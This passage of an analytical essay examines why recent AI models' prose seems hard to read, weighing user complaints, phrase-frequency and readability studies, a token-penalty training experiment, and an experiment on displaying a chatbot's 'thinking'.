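The next complaint came in August 2025, when users found OpenAI's newly launched GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and the backlash forced OpenAI to bring the older model back (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Some of those users had presumably grown attached to GPT-4o, so they may have missed a familiar personality as much as good prose.

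By January 2026, users were complaining that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. When someone raised this in *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, a question-and-answer session with developers, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing for another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

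GPT-5.2 also came in an Instant version, which OpenAI had advertised as better at technical writing. Altman was asked about GPT-5.2 in general, so we can't tell from his answer whether the replies people disliked came from a model that had reasoned at length.

### What later models changed

During 2026, many complaints shifted to Anthropic's Claude models, especially when they work as coding agents. People call the style "Claudish". Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for it, explains in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that its terms are ordinary in software engineering. The style stands out for how often Claude uses them, how it combines them and how much it compresses.

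In August, the newsletter The Daily Claude found three discussion threads within 24 hours in which developers said they could no longer read Claude Opus 5's writing. They complained of filler and self-correction, which are almost the opposite of compression, although a long reply can easily consist of overpacked sentences. Anthropic released a built-in "Concise" style the same day.

Newer models seem to have improved in some respects. In September, the technology publication Every reviewed Claude Fable 5.1 and found that it explained its work in plainer language than Fable 5. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's documents as clear, well structured and matched to the user's writing style, but a product announcement is not a neutral source.

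Counts of particular phrases are less favorable to the models. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human-written articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics, to find words and phrases the models overuse. Druck works for Graphite, a search marketing firm, which has published the data. Eleven well-known habits, such as the word "delve", had weakened by 21 to 50% across the model families, but new ones had replaced them. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 habits, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the habits found in either model appeared in both. Astra corrects things that nobody has said, with phrases such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as human writers do. Opus 5 uses "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as they do.

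Overall, Opus 5's choice of words was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4's, while Astra's was further from it than GPT-4.1's. So there is no steady trend towards or away from natural prose, at least up to September. The study doesn't cover the current models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4).

### How hard the prose is to read

A phrase can be overused without being difficult. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked instead for constructions that earlier experiments on people had linked to slower or more effortful reading:

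| Construction | Example from a model | Why it may be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause begins |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The literal reading fails |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which noun modifies which |
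| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | The reader has to remember the first word |
| Rare pair of words | "verified red" | The second word is hard to predict |

The study collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine large models (four Claude, three GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5), and chats or essays from five small open models. It compared these with film and television subtitles, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and high-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12.

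Compared with student essays, all nine large models used more rare word pairs and more often gave lifeless subjects verbs meant for living things. Compared with scripted speech, most models' chat responses also strung more nouns together, put related words further apart and left out "that" more often. Both baselines are fairly weak. An adult journalist would presumably also use more rare word pairs than a 14-year-old, and scripted speech has to be easy to follow at first hearing.

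The other comparison is more convincing. Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a construction becomes rarer after this, the model could have made the same point more plainly. Rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly became rarer. Machine translation pushes any text towards common wording, but it hardly changed the small Llama models' text, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

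The study didn't test the texts on readers. The claim that they are hard to understand is inferred from earlier reading experiments. That inference is reasonable for a sentence with several of these constructions but doubtful for "the job you hate". To measure how much the style affects readers, researchers would have to check the translations for errors, then time people reading the original and translated versions and test their comprehension.

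The study also didn't compare any model with reasoning on and off. All nine large models ran at a medium reasoning setting. The closest comparison is between three Olmo models from the same family. The effects were smallest in the base model, which only continues text, larger in the chat model, and largest in the reasoning model, where they resembled those in the large models. This is some evidence that something about reasoning models matters. But the chat and reasoning models were trained differently, and a technical fault gave the reasoning model a different standing instruction. Without a run in which the reasoning model answers directly, we can't separate the effects of its reasoning from those of its training.

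Reasoning doesn't seem to make difficult prose inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, clearly so in eight, although both models ran at the same reasoning setting.

### Four explanations

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, has suggested on social media that language from models' chains of thought is leaking into their answers. Chains of thought are full of shorthand, abandoned ideas and self-correction. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from users, so it taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. A model rewarded for repeating those ideas might well learn to repeat their wording too.

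A small test reported in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) complicates this explanation. Each of its 30 prompts asked for a particular output and nothing else. With thinking off, Claude Opus 4.8 failed eight of them. In four of those, the only problem was a line of deliberation at the start of the reply, in one case an explanation that the model didn't need any tools. Fable 5, which always has a separate place to reason, added nothing to the requested outputs. Anthropic warns in its notes that Opus 4.8 may reason in its visible reply when thinking is off. Here, switching off the chain of thought caused leakage instead of preventing it. Training on long chains of thought could still produce a habit of dense or self-correcting prose, but turning thinking off wouldn't fix that either.

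Altman attributes the worse writing to OpenAI's focus on other skills, and he knows what OpenAI focused on. If he is right, writing should recover when a company works on it, even if the model reasons as much as before. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 fits that, although Anthropic may have changed much else. But neglect doesn't explain why prose would get worse unless training for other skills also changes how the model writes.

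Clark and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Human language has to suit a listener with limited memory, so people include optional words that make a sentence easier to follow. When developers reward a model for correct code or mathematics, no listener is involved, and limits on how much text a model can handle may favour saying more in fewer words.

To show that such pressure can change grammar, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. A correct sentence earned

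reward = 1 − λ × number of tokens

where λ is the penalty for each token. The sentence could include an optional word, as in "the book that the professor wrote", or leave it out. In some runs, training also discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behaviour, with a strength β. In theory, the best strategy is then to multiply the odds of choosing the shorter version by

e^(λ × tokens saved ÷ β)

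Suppose the model originally left out "that" half the time. With β = 0.04 and the largest penalty in the experiment, λ = 0.1, saving one token multiplies the odds of leaving it out by e^2.5, or about 12. The model should then leave out "that" 92% of the time, without any instruction to be brief.

The penalty pushed the model towards shorter versions. Without a restraint on drift, even the smallest penalty made it leave out "that" almost every time, whereas people keep or drop the word depending on how predictable the next words are. The habit spread to phrases that weren't in the training, such as "sure (that)". Of the four unrelated constructions that Clark and colleagues tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the restraint on drift.

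The model wrote no chain of thought in this experiment, so training can make prose denser without any deliberation. It's unclear whether this explains Claude's or GPT's prose, because Clark and colleagues couldn't observe how companies train those models. Reasoning models write most of their tokens in the chain of thought, so pressure to save tokens would presumably act mainly there. The compressed style would then have to carry over into the answer, which would make Henderson's explanation part of this one.

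An OpenAI employee who posts on social media as roon attributes the change to readers, who tire of mannerisms they have seen many times and become irritated by prose that once seemed good. This would explain why people can prefer formulaic sympathy when they read one reply, yet complain about assistants they use every day. It also fits Druck's finding that the best-known habits have weakened while complaints continue, if readers learn to notice the new ones. However, the models must cause some of the irritation, since readers have good reason to tire of a phrase that appears 105 times as often as in human writing. An experimenter could test roon's explanation by showing the same unlabelled replies to people who use assistants daily and to people who rarely do. If only the daily users disliked them, familiarity would be the likely cause.

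More than one of these explanations could be true, and developers already know of at least one mannerism that training produced by accident. Models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins far too often, and Druck cites OpenAI's account of this as an example of how such habits arise.

Only Henderson's explanation directly involves the reasoning a model does before a particular answer, and even that explanation is about reasoning in general. If a model reasoned about a database and then wrote in shorthand, that would support his explanation without showing that reasoning about rules does any harm.

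### When readers can see the thinking

Many assistants display some of their thinking, or a summary of it, which can change how people judge an otherwise identical reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe two problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. GPT-4o wrote a short suggestion for each. Before replying to two of the three groups, the chatbot displayed a "thinking" statement for five seconds, about either emotional support or expert knowledge. The prompt for the suggestion was the same for all three groups.

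| Average rating | No thinking shown | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

Compared with people who saw no thinking, those who saw the emotional statement rated the chatbot as warmer, and those who saw the expert statement gave higher ratings for understanding and trust. The differences in competence ratings could easily be due to chance, although some people in the expertise group called the chatbot competent in their comments.

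The statements sounded like a specification. In one, the chatbot aimed to provide "a safe and supportive environment" and validate the user's feelings. Showing these statements of values made the chatbot seem warmer on average, not stiffer. But some people called it patronising or inauthentic. Another person liked the suggestion but found it too shallow, because the thinking had led them to expect something more empathetic and personal.

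The wait may have caused part of the effect. People who saw no thinking also had no five-second pause, and several of those who did wait took the pause as a sign of care. But the two groups that saw thinking waited equally long, so the wait can't explain the difference in emotional responsiveness between them.

The experiment gives reason to be cautious about complaints from users who can see a model's reasoning. A grieving user who sees a summary that mentions checking guidelines may find the reply colder, even if the check didn't change its wording. Mowshowitz was likewise reacting to o1's reasoning when he wondered if it was being "square". This is another reason to hide the chain of thought from raters.

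### Too many changes between releases

When people compare a new assistant with an old one, they are comparing models that may differ in size, training data, rewards and intended personality. The companies may also have rewritten the rules. Suppose the old model reads a specification and answers directly (C), while the new one reasons about the specification first (D). The drop in ratings is then

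C(old) − D(new) = [C(old) − C(new)] + [C(new) − D(new)]

The first bracket covers everything that changed apart from reasoning, and the second is how much reasoning worsens the prose when the rules are present. Complaints reflect only the sum of the two. The second bracket also isn't the extra loss that the claim predicts, because reasoning might worsen the prose just as much without any rules.

Outsiders can't always measure C(new) either. A developer who tries to switch off thinking in Claude Fable 5 gets an error message, according to *Claude Fable 5*, so only Anthropic could run the missing condition for such a model. For models that offer both modes, the matched comparisons of writing and conversation are better evidence than complaints, and they mostly showed small effects. Training against explicit criteria can make replies worse even without reasoning, so bad prose in a new release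 could easily come from a change in the rewards.

People who strongly dislike a reply are also more likely to post about it than people who find it natural. A model with more users will attract more complaints even if its writing is no worse.

In one anecdote, however, a detailed set of writing rules apparently made the prose better. In *Pairing with AI #2*, a developer gave Opus 5 rules based on Simplified Technical English, a standard written for aircraft manuals. After a few days, the developer called the change "transformational" and found the model intelligible at last, without its strange analogies, invented jargon or convoluted sentences. This is weak evidence too, because the developer wrote the rules, knew when they were in force and didn't compare replies with thinking on and off. One person in The Daily Claude's threads had also tried custom styles and standing instructions, but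 still put side projects on hold rather than read the output.
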